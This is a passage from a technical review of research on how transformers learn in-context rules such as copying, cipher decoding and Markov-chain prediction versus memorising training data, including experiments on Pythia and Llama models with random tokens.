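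The parallel is imperfect, since a period of 3 divides both 6 and 9, yet Liu and colleagues mention no similar success there. They also trained a model with a different position code, one that represents the distance between two tokens, and it remained accurate on the unseen period of 7. GPT-2's way of encoding position, as well as the uniform keywords, may therefore have contributed to the cipher model's narrowness.

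### Keywords of varying length

The obvious remedy is to vary the keyword length during training. Korrapati and colleagues trained another model on keywords of 4 to 32 letters, with every length equally likely. Its accuracy rose gradually, then levelled off at around 70%, even with 1,535 pairs in the prompt, enough for 47 full cycles of even the longest keyword.

The pairs contained enough information to find the answer. A hand-written decoder that tracked every length still consistent with the pairs, and answered only when all those lengths gave the same answer, reached 100% at about 32 pairs. Korrapati and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or was trained too briefly, and suggest starting with a fixed length and introducing others gradually.

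Other networks have learned to adapt to a varying distance. Greydanus trained an LSTM to recover Vigenère keywords from ciphertext and plaintext without being told their length. It was more than 99% accurate on keywords of up to six letters, but it needed at least a million training examples. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on one earlier symbol, at a distance that changed from sequence to sequence. Three layers were enough to compare how well each candidate distance explained the sequence so far and use the best one, but two layers of attention alone were not enough.

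The cipher model had 12 layers, so depth is unlikely to have been the obstacle. But its task was harder, because there were 29 possible lengths and the repetition was in the shifts, which did not appear in the prompt. The model had to compute the shifts from the pairs before it could compare them.

A transformer can fail at arithmetic on repeating patterns even when its training includes many periods. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had a transformer add two repeating strings of digits, keeping only the last digit of each sum. A Vigenère cipher does something similar when it adds a repeating keyword to a text. The model got 94.7% of digits right on combinations of periods from training but only 29.8% on held-out combinations, even though training had included each period in other combinations. A seven-layer version got 57.2% on the held-out combinations.

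Korrapati and colleagues report no test of the cipher model on random letters, so it is hard to tell how much of its 70% score comes from decoding and how much from knowledge of English. English could account for a good deal of it, since the person in Shannon's experiment scored 69% from knowledge of English alone. The score alone doesn't prove that the model decodes, but some decoding seems likely, because Shannon's text included spaces, which are easier to guess than letters, and a small network is probably worse at guessing than a person.

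Random letters would be especially useful because the possible explanations predict very different scores. A model that relied only on English would fall to 3.8%. A model that reused the shift from a single fixed distance back could reach about 50% at most, because even the best distances that fit in the prompt (840, 1,260 and 1,440 pairs) are each multiples of only 14 of the 29 keyword lengths. If the model still scored 70% on random letters, it would have to be adjusting the distance to suit the prompt, at least for some keywords.

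## How the training data decides whether a general rule is learned

Korrapati and colleagues trained a model on Vigenère data with varied keywords, all 32 letters long. The model worked on new 32-letter keywords but not on 20-letter ones, so what a model learns to work out from the prompt may depend on what varies in its training data. Several groups have studied this directly by training small models on artificial data, changing one property of the data at a time, and observing when a general rule replaced memorised statistics.

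### From symbol frequencies to copying

The clearest case is a copying task in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024). Each training sequence had 64 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 64. Symbol frequencies followed a power law, so a few symbols were common and most were rare. In each sequence, a segment of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice, with random symbols around the two copies. The distance between the copies varied, so the model could not succeed by always copying from a fixed distance back. Each training step used 50 new sequences.

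Song and colleagues tested the model on new sequences of the same kind and on a second set in which all 64 symbols were equally likely and the repeated segment had 25 symbols, longer than any in training. On the second set, a model that always predicts the most common training symbol is right one time in 64.

A transformer with two attention layers learned in two phases. At first it learned only which symbols were common, so its error fell on sequences like those in training but not on the uniform ones. At around step 2,000, after some 100,000 sequences, it learned to copy, and its error dropped sharply on both tests. The copying rule worked even for symbol frequencies and segment lengths absent from the training data. Eventually the model made fewer errors on the uniform sequences than on those like the training data, which Song and colleagues attribute to the stronger signal from a longer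 repeat. Larger transformers, with up to eight layers, showed a similar sudden drop.

A transformer with one attention layer never got past the first phase. After 20,000 steps, the probabilities it gave to the symbols almost exactly matched their training frequencies, on both tests. It is as close to a pure frequency memoriser as any model in this literature. (Copying of this kind takes two attention layers working together.)

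The experiment also checks whether random text works as a test. Song and colleagues knew from inspecting the one-layer model's probabilities that it had stored only frequencies, and it failed on uniform symbols, as expected. The two-layer model improved steadily on familiar sequences during the first phase, before it had learned the rule. A researcher who looked only at those sequences could easily have concluded that it had already learned the rule.

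### Too few segments to need a rule

In the main experiment, the repeated segments were new in every sequence. Song and colleagues then drew the segments from a fixed pool instead. As they reduced the pool from 1,000 segments to 750, the model needed more training steps to learn the copying rule. With fewer than about 740 segments, it did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, although when the pool was small, it still made few errors on segments from it.

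The likely reason is that memorising the pool makes copying unnecessary. A model that has memorised 100 segments can recognise one from its first few symbols and complete it, whether or not it appeared earlier in the sequence, so training does little to encourage copying. With a pool of 740, the model sees each segment in about 1,350 different sequences over 20,000 training steps, which gives it ample opportunity to memorise them all.

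The figure of 740 is specific to this model and this length of training. With pools slightly larger than that, the model still learned the rule, but more slowly, so a longer run might have succeeded with fewer segments.

Repetition also has to be common enough for copying to improve the model's predictions. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied both natural and artificial training text. They found that induction heads, the attention heads that carry out the lookup rule, form when two-token sequences repeat often and reliably enough. Model size did not affect when these heads appeared.

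### How many keys a cipher solver needs

Shen and Smith ran a comparable experiment with their cryptogram solver, which decodes English without any example pairs. They trained ten copies of the model on the same number of examples each, but varied the number of different substitution keys from 10 to 10,000. They then tested every copy on English encrypted with new keys. The copy trained on 1,500 keys decoded this text accurately, but the copy trained on 1,000 did not.

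The failure at 1,000 keys can't be due to letter pairings missing from the training data. Under a random key, each ciphertext letter has a 1 in 26 chance of standing for any given plaintext letter, so a pool of 100 keys already contains about 98% of the possible pairings. In a pool of 1,000 keys, each pairing occurs in about 38 of them.

The success at 1,500 also cannot come from reusing the closest stored key, because that key would typically match a new one on only five or six letters.

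A better explanation is that a small pool makes the task easier. A model that has stored 1,000 keys needs only about 10 bits of evidence from the ciphertext to pick one of them, while picking one of all 26! keys takes about 88 bits. The model with stored keys can therefore decode shorter texts from the training pool, and lower its training loss faster, than a model with a general method. Shen and Smith's results fit this. All ten copies reached a low training loss, but the ones that failed on new keys got there much sooner, so judging the copies by training loss alone would have favoured the ones that failed.

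The copies trained on 750 and 1,000 keys had high accuracy on new keys early in training, but it then fell quickly and only partly recovered. They seem to have learned a fairly general method and then mostly lost it.

### Four reference predictors

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give the most detailed account of how a model can gain a general rule and then lose it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are sequences where the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. With ten symbols, these probabilities form a table of ten rows, one for each possible current symbol, and each row gives the probabilities of the next symbol.

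Gibson and colleagues drew K random tables before training and generated each training sequence from one of them. They then tested the model on sequences from new random tables. The new tables serve the same purpose as random plaintext in the cipher test, because the model can't predict their contents from anything stored in its weights.

They compared the model's predictions with those of four ideal predictors. Two of these ignore the training tables and use only the prompt:

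- 1-Gen counts how often each symbol has appeared.
- 2-Gen counts what followed the current symbol each time it appeared before. This is the lookup rule, except that it averages over all earlier occurrences instead of copying from one.

The other two have stored the K training tables. They work out which table probably produced the prompt, then predict from that table:

- 1-Mem identifies the table from the counts of single symbols.
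- 2-Mem identifies it from the counts of neighbouring symbols.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose there are three symbols and only two training tables. In one table, a is followed by b or c with equal probability, and b and c are always followed by a. In the other, all three symbols are equally likely at every step. The prompt is:

`a b a c a b a`

The predictions for the next symbol, calculated here for illustration, are as follows. (For the first two rows, the calculation uses plain counts and leaves out the correction that an ideal predictor makes when the prompt is short.)

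| Predictor | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2-Gen | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 1-Mem | 11% | 45% | 45% |
| 2-Mem | under 1% | 50% | 50% |

If the prompt came from the first training table, the true probabilities are 0%, 50% and 50%. After seven symbols, 2-Mem's estimates are almost exactly right, while 2-Gen's are less accurate because the prompt contains only three examples of what follows a. Memorising works better on training tables, and its advantage is greatest when the prompt is short. But if the prompt came from a new table in which b follows a two times in three, 2-Gen's estimate for b would approach the true probability as the prompt grew, while 2-Mem's would stay at 50%.

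### A race and a limit on memory

Early in training, the transformers predicted much like 1-Gen, whatever the number of tables. What happened next depended on K.

| Training tables | After the early 1-Gen phase |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | A sudden switch to 2-Gen, then eventually 2-Mem |
| More than about 7,000 | A sudden switch to 2-Gen, which lasts |

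The lower threshold arises from how quickly each method forms. Memorising takes longer when there are more tables, while 2-Gen takes about the same time however many there are. Once one method predicts better than the other, the model relies on it more and training improves the other less, so a small early lead can determine which method the model ends up using.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned the general rule relative to how quickly it memorised. When they slowed learning in the part of the network that 2-Gen depends on, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which table each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. The slowed network had the same structure as the original, so this threshold cannot be set by what a network is able to represent.

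Close to the threshold, the outcome also depends on chance. Sixty-four runs with 94 tables differed only in their random starting point, yet some switched to 2-Gen early and the others had not switched after 50,000 steps.

Something similar happens with real data. *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?* (2026) trained models on written-out tunes. With a context of 96 tokens, six of ten runs learned to copy repeated passages, but only after long plateaus. The usual rule for stopping a run that no longer improves would have ended two of those six before they learned. With a context of 192 tokens, every run learned to copy. Success at the longer lengths also depended on transposing the training tunes into other keys, which presents the same repeats in different notes. A single model's failure on a copying test may therefore reflect its random start or stopping time as much as its training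 data.

The upper threshold, near 7,000 tables, seems to reflect a limit on memory. Above it, the network can't store and retrieve enough tables for 2-Mem to reach a lower training loss than 2-Gen. Below it, 2-Mem can still do so, and a network that has learned the general rule will drop it if training goes on long enough. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from runs in which 2-Gen lasted longer as K approached that value, since no run can show that 2-Gen would last forever. A second method gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising network, removing one layer from the part that turns a stored table into a prediction lowered the threshold tenfold, as expected if memory is the limit.

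Two theoretical studies of other tasks reach similar conclusions. In the simplified model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents that mix several topics. Above a certain number of topics, the model first learns the general solution and later switches to one specialised in the training topics. The general solution lasts longer as topics are added.

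Shen and Smith's solvers trained on 750 and 1,000 keys also seem to have learned a general method that later faded, although nobody has traced the cause in those solvers. Korrapati and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing a new key for every prompt.

### Why four comparisons tell more than a pass or a fail

If a researcher tested only whether these transformers did as well on new tables as on old ones, a network following 1-Gen would pass, because it treats all tables alike. But it ignores the order of the symbols, which is all that distinguishes a Markov chain from a set of frequencies. The comparison with four predictors shows both that such a network generalises and that its rule is crude.

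Researchers can also learn more from a failure. The network may have memorised the tables using single symbols or neighbouring ones, and researchers can compare saved copies from throughout the run to see whether it ever had the general rule. The last section's comparison of the Vigenère model with a rule that reuses the shift from 32 places back has the same advantage, because it accounts for the model's failures as well as its successes.

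Comparing a network's predictions with those of the four methods does not always show how the network works. With many tables, 1-Gen and 1-Mem both predict nearly equal probabilities for all symbols, so it is hard to tell which of them the network resembles. The network could also follow a fifth method that the comparison leaves out. And different circuits can make similar predictions. Gibson and colleagues showed that the type of circuit that usually memorises tables can predict almost exactly as 2-Gen does, given enough capacity and enough tables.

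### The same text in order and shuffled

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, also used an ideal predictor as a benchmark, but they drew a new source for every training sequence, so there was no fixed set of sources to memorise. The ideal predictor is given the kind of source and the distribution of its parameters, but has to estimate the parameters for each sequence from the sequence so far. No predictor can do better on average on sequences of the same kind as in training.

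One of their experiments isolates what a model gains from token order. They trained two four-layer transformers on Markov chains with 64 symbols, one on the original sequences and the other on the same sequences with every token after the first shuffled. Shuffling preserves the token frequencies but destroys any link between neighbours, so the second model could learn which tokens were common in a sequence but could not learn to copy.

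Both models then read the same unshuffled sequences. On sources where each symbol had a few strongly preferred successors, the model trained on ordered text predicted the next token better than the other model by 0.263 bits after 64 tokens. This nearly matched the ideal predictor's advantage of 0.262 bits over a version of itself that used only frequencies. The gap between the two models kept growing with prompt length and reached 0.91 bits after 1,024 tokens.

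Feder and Urbanke also tested the models on sources whose tokens were independent of one another, so their order carried no information. The model trained on ordered text did slightly worse there than the one trained on shuffled text, and the ideal predictor also did slightly worse than its frequency-only version. This happens because a predictor that allows for copying assigns some probability to it until the evidence rules it out.

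In a test on random text, a string of independent tokens with no planted repeat contains nothing for a lookup rule to find, and a model that has learned the rule should do a little worse on it than a model that has not. Researchers therefore have to plant something that can be looked up, such as a second copy of the string or a set of cipher pairs, before they can treat a low score as evidence that a model has not learned the rule.

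The models in these experiments had at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke warn that even if a transformer's loss matches the ideal predictor's, that does not prove the transformer calculates its predictions in the same way.

### Functions instead of text

Most research on task diversity uses numerical functions, following the design that Garg and colleagues introduced. Some studies find that models generalise well beyond their training and others find that they do not, so the results look contradictory at first.

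Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten variables. Each function is a list of ten weights, which can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They took training functions only from directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested the models on all directions. When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on directions like those in training. Above 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including those almost opposite the fixed one. The threshold stayed near 120° when the researchers changed the number of variables or layers, and moved to about 135° when they added noise to the outputs.

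The generalisation is less impressive than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a fixed one, so the models had trained on most of the space before they generalised to the rest. With three variables the figure is 75%. Still, the remaining directions are the ones least like the training functions, and a predictor that made ideal use of the training distribution would treat them as impossible and fail on them. The transformers did better there than this ideal predictor because they had not made full use of the limits on their training data.

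Given only a few examples, however, the models trained on narrow ranges predicted familiar functions more accurately than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting a linear function. 2-Mem has the same trade-off on Markov chains.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training functions from 4 to 2,048, across 480 models. Models trained on few functions failed even on new functions from their training range. Those trained on many functions from a narrow range generalised within that range but not outside it. Models generalised everywhere only when they were trained on many functions from a wide range. Diversity therefore depends on how different the training tasks are, as well as how many there are. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, measures diversity by how little the sets of tasks overlap, and proves for a simplified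 transformer that greater diversity shortens the plateau before in-context learning appears.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained separate models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each model on all three. Each model succeeded on the kind of function it was trained on. When given examples of another kind, it produced roughly the best fit possible with its training kind, so a model trained on linear functions responded to quadratic data with roughly the best linear fit. A model trained on all three kinds did about as well on unfamiliar functions as the best single-kind model for those functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues also found that models failed on kinds of function outside their training data.

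The two sets of results are compatible. The functions that Goddard and colleagues held back were still linear, so a method for fitting linear functions would work on all of them. Wang and colleagues changed the kind of function, and training on linear functions does not require a model to learn how to fit nonlinear ones.

### What varied in training and what stayed fixed

Whether a model passes a test on unfamiliar data therefore depends on which property the test changes and whether that property varied in training. Two of Feder and Urbanke's other experiments illustrate this.

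In one experiment, each token stood for a column and a row, like one of the 64 squares of a chessboard. The two changed independently, so the next column depended only on the current column and the next row only on the current row. The labelling of the squares stayed the same throughout training. Feder and Urbanke then relabelled the squares at random, which amounts to a substitution cipher. The relabelled sequences were still Markov chains, and counting what followed each token would eventually have predicted them well. But the transformer kept treating each label as its old column and row. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was still 2.309 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. Feder and Urbanke had calculated from the training data alone that an excess of 2.237 bits would remain however long the prompt became.

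The other experiment used a smaller board of 16 squares and a new labelling for every training sequence, so the model had to work out from each prompt which labels belonged together. Two-layer models did no better than a predictor that ignores columns and rows. Eight-layer models with four times as much training data had an excess of 0.040 bits, close to the ideal of 0.038. The two experiments are not exactly comparable because the boards differed in size, but the contrast is clear. The model built a fixed labelling into its weights but learned to infer a changing one from the prompt. When a property varies between training sequences, it becomes useful to infer it from the prompt, but the model still needs enough capacity and training to learn how.

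Wang and colleagues found the same pattern within a single task. Their models had to find an earlier example that matched the current one and output its label. Training on a wider range of labels made the models better at retrieving labels they had not seen in training. In a harder version of the task, a model had to evaluate a linear function to decide which examples matched, and more varied training labels again improved results on new labels. But when the hidden function was quadratic, the extra variety did not help, even though the prompt contained the right label. The models could retrieve unfamiliar labels, but only when they knew the rule for deciding which examples matched.

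Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model openly released by Meta, showed a similar split. It scored close to the 10% expected from guessing when it had to learn a random mapping from words to ten labels, but did much better when the same examples repeated and it could look up the answer. The task was possible, since a small transformer trained specifically on the random mappings learned to do it.

The random letters in the cipher test were all familiar from training. *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) examines a harder test, with symbols that never occurred in training. It proves that transformers can learn to judge relations between new symbols, such as whether two of them are the same, if the training data is large and varied enough. It also proves that large transformers fail to repeat a symbol they never saw in training, unless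 researchers make a small change to the attention heads. A model may therefore be unable to copy an unfamiliar letter even if it copies any string of familiar ones perfectly.

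## Large language models given sequences of random tokens

Researchers designed the training data for the small models in the previous sections. A large language model trains on billions or trillions of tokens from the web, and nobody can check everything it may have memorised. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) linked the benefit of in-context examples to memorised test questions. By contrast, Olsson and colleagues had concluded that such a model completes [A][B] … [A] with [B] whatever the two tokens are. Niu and colleagues tested both positions with random tokens. Their models copied the tokens well, but less well when the tokens were rarer.

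### Test questions that a model may remember

Golchin and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 had memorised questions from four public test sets. They showed it the first part of a question and asked for the rest. Given "How many cubic feet of space does a", it answered "gallon of water occupy?", exactly as in the original. Before each attempt, they showed it 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 other questions from the same set.

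With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the questions exactly or almost exactly, depending on the set. With 100 or more examples, it reproduced 24% to 75%. On three of the four sets, examples also made GPT-4 more accurate at the task, and the correlation between accuracy and memorisation was 0.88 to 1.00. On the fourth, which asks whether one sentence implies another, the correlation was negative. In nearly every condition, GPT-4 was more accurate on the questions it could reproduce than on the others.

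These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares only five prompt sizes, and extra examples could improve both memory and accuracy without either causing the other. A model can also score on the memory test partly through in-context learning. One set pairs a sentence containing an ambiguous pronoun with a second sentence that replaces the pronoun with a name. Given "James asked Robert for a favor but he refused" and enough similar examples, a model could work out "Robert refused" without having seen it before. The highest figure, 75%, came from this set. GPT-4 could not have guessed the question about the gallon of water, so it had surely memorised some of the questions. But the study doesn't show how much of the benefit of examples came from memory.

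### Four tasks made of random tokens

Niu and colleagues avoided the problem by building prompts that no training text could plausibly contain. They tested ten Pythia models, an openly released family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and four of Meta's Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The Pythia models all trained on The Pile, a public collection of text. Each task had 1,000 prompts, and a model scored a point when its most probable next token was correct.

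The table illustrates the four tasks. Real prompts were often longer.

| Task | Example prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | `Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids` | `node` |
| Copying with gaps | `lamp river nine cold shirt gate moon apple sand lamp river nine ten paper gate` | `moon` |
| Word index (here, the second word) | `40 ids node -> ids; Tim crane yes -> crane; total mark Yolk ->` | `mark` |
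| Word content (here, "ids" means "gluten" and "crane" means "lamp") | `40 ids node -> gluten; Tim crane yes -> lamp; mark ids total ->` | `gluten` |

In the literal copying task, the prompt contains a random prefix, the answer, some random filler and then the prefix again, and the model has to produce the answer. When the prefix and the filler both had 5, 10 or 20 tokens, every model with at least 410 million parameters scored 93% or more, and Pythia-12B scored at least 98.4%. The three smallest models scored under 8%. The larger models must have been using the prompt, because Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and a model that ignored the first copy would almost never be right.

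This refutes the idea that in-context learning always relies on memory, but Golchin and colleagues did not claim that. They asked how much of it comes from memory, and GPT-4 could have remembered benchmark questions while also being able to copy random tokens.

### How many tokens must repeat

The lookup rule needs only one matching token, but the models did much better with several. The next table gives the accuracy of literal copying with ten tokens of filler. The "instruct" model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained further to follow instructions.

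| Prefix length | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 69.4% | 82.2% | 92.0% | 39.6% |
| 2 tokens | 91.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 tokens | 97.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 tokens | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A one-token prefix is the [A][B] … [A] case that Olsson and colleagues described. A model could have learned the rule and still get these low scores. In ordinary text, one repeated word is weak evidence that a passage is repeating, because words like "of" recur constantly, usually with something new after them. Two repeated words in a row are much stronger evidence. A good predictor of web text should therefore copy less readily after one matching token than after two, even if it can always find the earlier token.

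The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B support this reading, since they differ by 52 percentage points after one repeated token but by less than 3 after two. The extra training probably raised the amount of evidence the model needs before it copies, and evidently did not destroy its ability to copy.

Gaps may lower accuracy for a similar reason. With ten tokens each of prefix and filler, Pythia-12B scored 99.9% without a gap, 84.4% with a five-token gap and 70.7% with a ten-token gap. A one-token lookup would still succeed with a gap, because the token just before the answer is the same in both passages. Copying from a fixed distance back would also work, because the two gaps are equally long. But with a gap, only one token next to the answer matches, and 70.7% is within the 62% to 83% that Pythia-12B scored with one-token prefixes. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proposes that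 models mix matching by context with matching by position and do neither exactly.

### Tasks that lookup cannot solve

The lookup rule doesn't help in the word index task, because the word after the previous arrow was the answer to a different list. The model has to work out which position the answers come from in the examples, then choose the word in that position from a new list. The next table shows how often two models picked the right word from a list of four.

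| Word to pick | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Choosing one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time, so Pythia-12B had hardly learned to pick the middle words. The last word always comes just before the arrow, so a model can find it without counting. When the lists had 20 words, Pythia-12B still picked the last one 90.3% of the time, but the first only 14.6%.

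Stored word frequencies don't help with any of the four positions, so a lack of familiar statistics can't explain why the middle ones are so much harder. The models' procedure for tracking positions was poor. Tests on random tokens can therefore reveal a weak procedure as well as a memorised answer.

The word content task resembles ordinary classification, with one word in each list determining the label. With two labels and no distracting words, Pythia-12B scored 99.4%, but lookup is enough for that version because the signal word comes right before the arrow. With ten distracting words, it scored 66.9%, where chance is 50%. The model then has to find which word in each list matters, and a single earlier match is no longer enough to determine the label.

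### Copying gets worse as tokens get rarer

Most of the tokens in these tasks were words very familiar to the models, though their order was new. Unless they state otherwise, Niu and colleagues drew the tokens from the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, and describe them as frequent, full words.

Testing unfamiliar tokens requires an estimate of how often each one occurs. Counting tokens across a web-scale collection takes a great deal of computing, and many developers don't release their training data, so the experiments used each token's number in the model's vocabulary instead. Pythia and Llama use vocabularies built by byte pair encoding, which starts from small units such as single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common sequences are joined early and get low numbers, so a high number suggests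 a rare token.

Niu and colleagues divided Pythia's vocabulary into 51 bands, mostly of 1,000 tokens each, and ran the literal copying task with tokens from one band at a time. Accuracy fell as the tokens' index numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.70 for the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 for the 12-billion one. The Llama models showed the same trend over their first 100,000 tokens, with correlations from −0.63 to −0.94, and their accuracy dropped sharply where a block of rare, non-English tokens begins. So Olsson and colleagues' claim that copying works "regardless of what A and B are" is wrong, at least if it means that copying works equally well for all tokens.

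A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. A fall from 99% to 97% could produce the same correlation of −0.7 as a fall from 99% to 60%. Niu and colleagues show the size of the drop only in graphs.

Vocabulary number is also an imperfect measure of frequency. Niu and colleagues note that developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they use for training. A fragment added to the vocabulary early may also rarely appear alone, because later steps merged it into longer tokens. The results suggest that something besides frequency matters. Words from the Brown corpus gave 98.6% to 99.9% accuracy, better than any of the 51 bands. The band with the lowest numbers should contain some of the most frequent tokens, but many of them are single characters or pieces of words.

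### The effect of rarity over training

The Pythia project saved copies of its models throughout their 143,000 training steps, so Niu and colleagues could follow the effect over time. Up to step 512, Pythia-12B copied almost nothing, scoring between 0.1% and 0.8% on the most frequent bands at some checkpoints and zero otherwise. By step 1,000 it had begun to copy, mostly with common tokens, and the correlation between accuracy and vocabulary number across the larger models was about −0.95. By steps 2,000 to 4,000, the gap between common and rare tokens had narrowed. The correlation weakened to about −0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

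Niu and colleagues conclude that neither more training nor a larger model would close the gap. Their evidence is fairly good within the Pythia family, where the gap was about the same size in models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but weaker for models in general. Among the three Llama models without instruction training, the correlation weakened from −0.89 at 1 billion parameters to −0.63 at 8 billion.

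Translation from examples developed differently. Niu and colleagues gave the models pairs of common words, such as "cat" and "Katze", and asked them to translate another word. This task requires stored knowledge as well as a pattern from the prompt. Performance rose gradually, late into training, with no sudden jump between steps 512 and 1,000.

### A faulty rule or poorly learned tokens

Niu and colleagues take the effect of rarity as evidence that in-context learning "does not amount to the implementation of an independent symbolic algorithm". Such an algorithm would treat every symbol alike, but a transformer can't apply a rule to a symbol directly. It first converts each token into a list of numbers learned in training, and at the end converts its result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a rare token's numbers are poorly learned, the same rule could work well for common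 tokens and fail for rare ones.

In the extreme case, a symbol never appears in training, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that ordinary large transformers cannot repeat it. There is also evidence of milder problems with rare tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking a model's weights, affects these tokens disproportionately.

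A model's expectations could have the same effect even if it represents every token well. Suppose copying adds 10 to a token's score. Scores are logarithmic, so this multiplies the token's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the strongest alternative has a weight of 0.1, a token that starts at 1 in 1,000 ends at 22 and becomes the top prediction. With the same increase, a token that starts at 1 in 10 million reaches only 0.002, which is still below the alternative. These numbers are only illustrative, but a model could fail on rare tokens in this way even if its lookup worked perfectly.

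The strongest evidence that the rule is the same for common and rare tokens comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose team included three researchers from the earlier study. They used the literal copying task again with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this time counting how often each token occurs in The Pile. They used only whole, lowercase words and gave every frequency band the same mix of word lengths. The four main bands covered a roughly 150-fold range of frequencies.

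For each band of word frequency, Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for a small set of connections inside the model that could do the task. The sets looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found with one band also worked on the others, and in models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the performance of a full set. They found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations for common and rare words. As a check, they applied the same methods to small models they had trained to use two different rules, and detected the difference.

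The four larger models scored at least 92.9%, so their accuracy on common and rare whole words differed by at most about 7 points, a modest effect for a large change in frequency. The effect for the rarest tokens remains unclear because the lowest band had too few suitable words to be included in the main comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues excluded the word fragments, digits and foreign scripts that were in the original 51 bands.

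The choice of tokens may matter more than either study emphasises. With a five-token prefix and ten tokens of filler, Pythia-160M scored 48.5% in the first study and at least 92.9% in the second. Pythia-70M scored 5.9% in the first and between 30% and 67% in the second. The stricter selection of words may explain much of the difference. The model version may also have contributed, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found in early tests that Pythia models trained on text without duplicate documents copied less well. From the first set of scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that Pythia-160M had barely learned to copy.

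On balance, the evidence favours a single copying procedure whose success depends on the tokens being copied. Models don't copy all tokens equally well, as Niu and colleagues say, but they could still have a general rule for copying. Niu and colleagues attribute the differences to statistics about which tokens occur together, although their test varied only the frequency of individual tokens.

Mixing common and rare tokens in one prompt would help to separate the explanations. If the models fail mainly when the prefix is rare, they have trouble finding the match. If they fail mainly when the answer is rare, either they have trouble producing it or the token probabilities they learned in training outweigh the copying. Niu and colleagues drew all the tokens in a prompt from the same band, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Examining the model's internals doesn't easily distinguish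 them either, because a pre-trained model's internal state at each token often combines the prompt with stored knowledge, as *In-Context Algebra* (2025) points out.

### Random strings on the web

Models trained on web data encounter some random-looking text during training, because web pages and source code contain many strings with no linguistic structure, such as passwords, encryption keys, serial numbers and hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a file or message. The Pile includes a large amount of code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Git, the system behind that site, traditionally labels each saved version of a project with a 40-character hash made up of digits and the letters a to f.

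Random-looking strings such as hashes and identifiers often appear more than once in a document. A log may repeat the same identifier on every line, and a discussion of a software bug may mention the same hash several times. There are 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible 40-character hexadecimal hashes, so a model can't normally predict one from memory. Once a hash has appeared, though, the model can predict its next appearance almost perfectly by copying it, which saves up to 160 bits. Training on such documents therefore rewards the same skill that tests of literal copying measure.

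A model still can't have memorised the particular sequences that Niu and colleagues used, but it could have learned to copy meaningless strings directly from examples in The Pile. Success on random tokens then shows that the model learned a general skill, but not that it went far beyond its training. Some tests resemble these training examples more closely than others. A hash is made up of only 16 different characters, while Niu and colleagues mostly used whole words in random order, which are probably much rarer on the web.

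How much this matters depends on how often random strings repeat in the training data, which Niu and colleagues did not measure. Comparing a model trained with such strings to one trained without them would show whether they help. Until then, it is safer to say that random tokens appear in an unfamiliar order than that they are entirely unlike anything in the training data.

### How tokenisers split random letters

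Unlike the small cipher models, which read one letter at a time, large language models usually read tokens that can contain several letters. The tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, joins neighbouring letters that happen to form an entry in its vocabulary, so a researcher who gives a model random letters has less control over the test than it appears.

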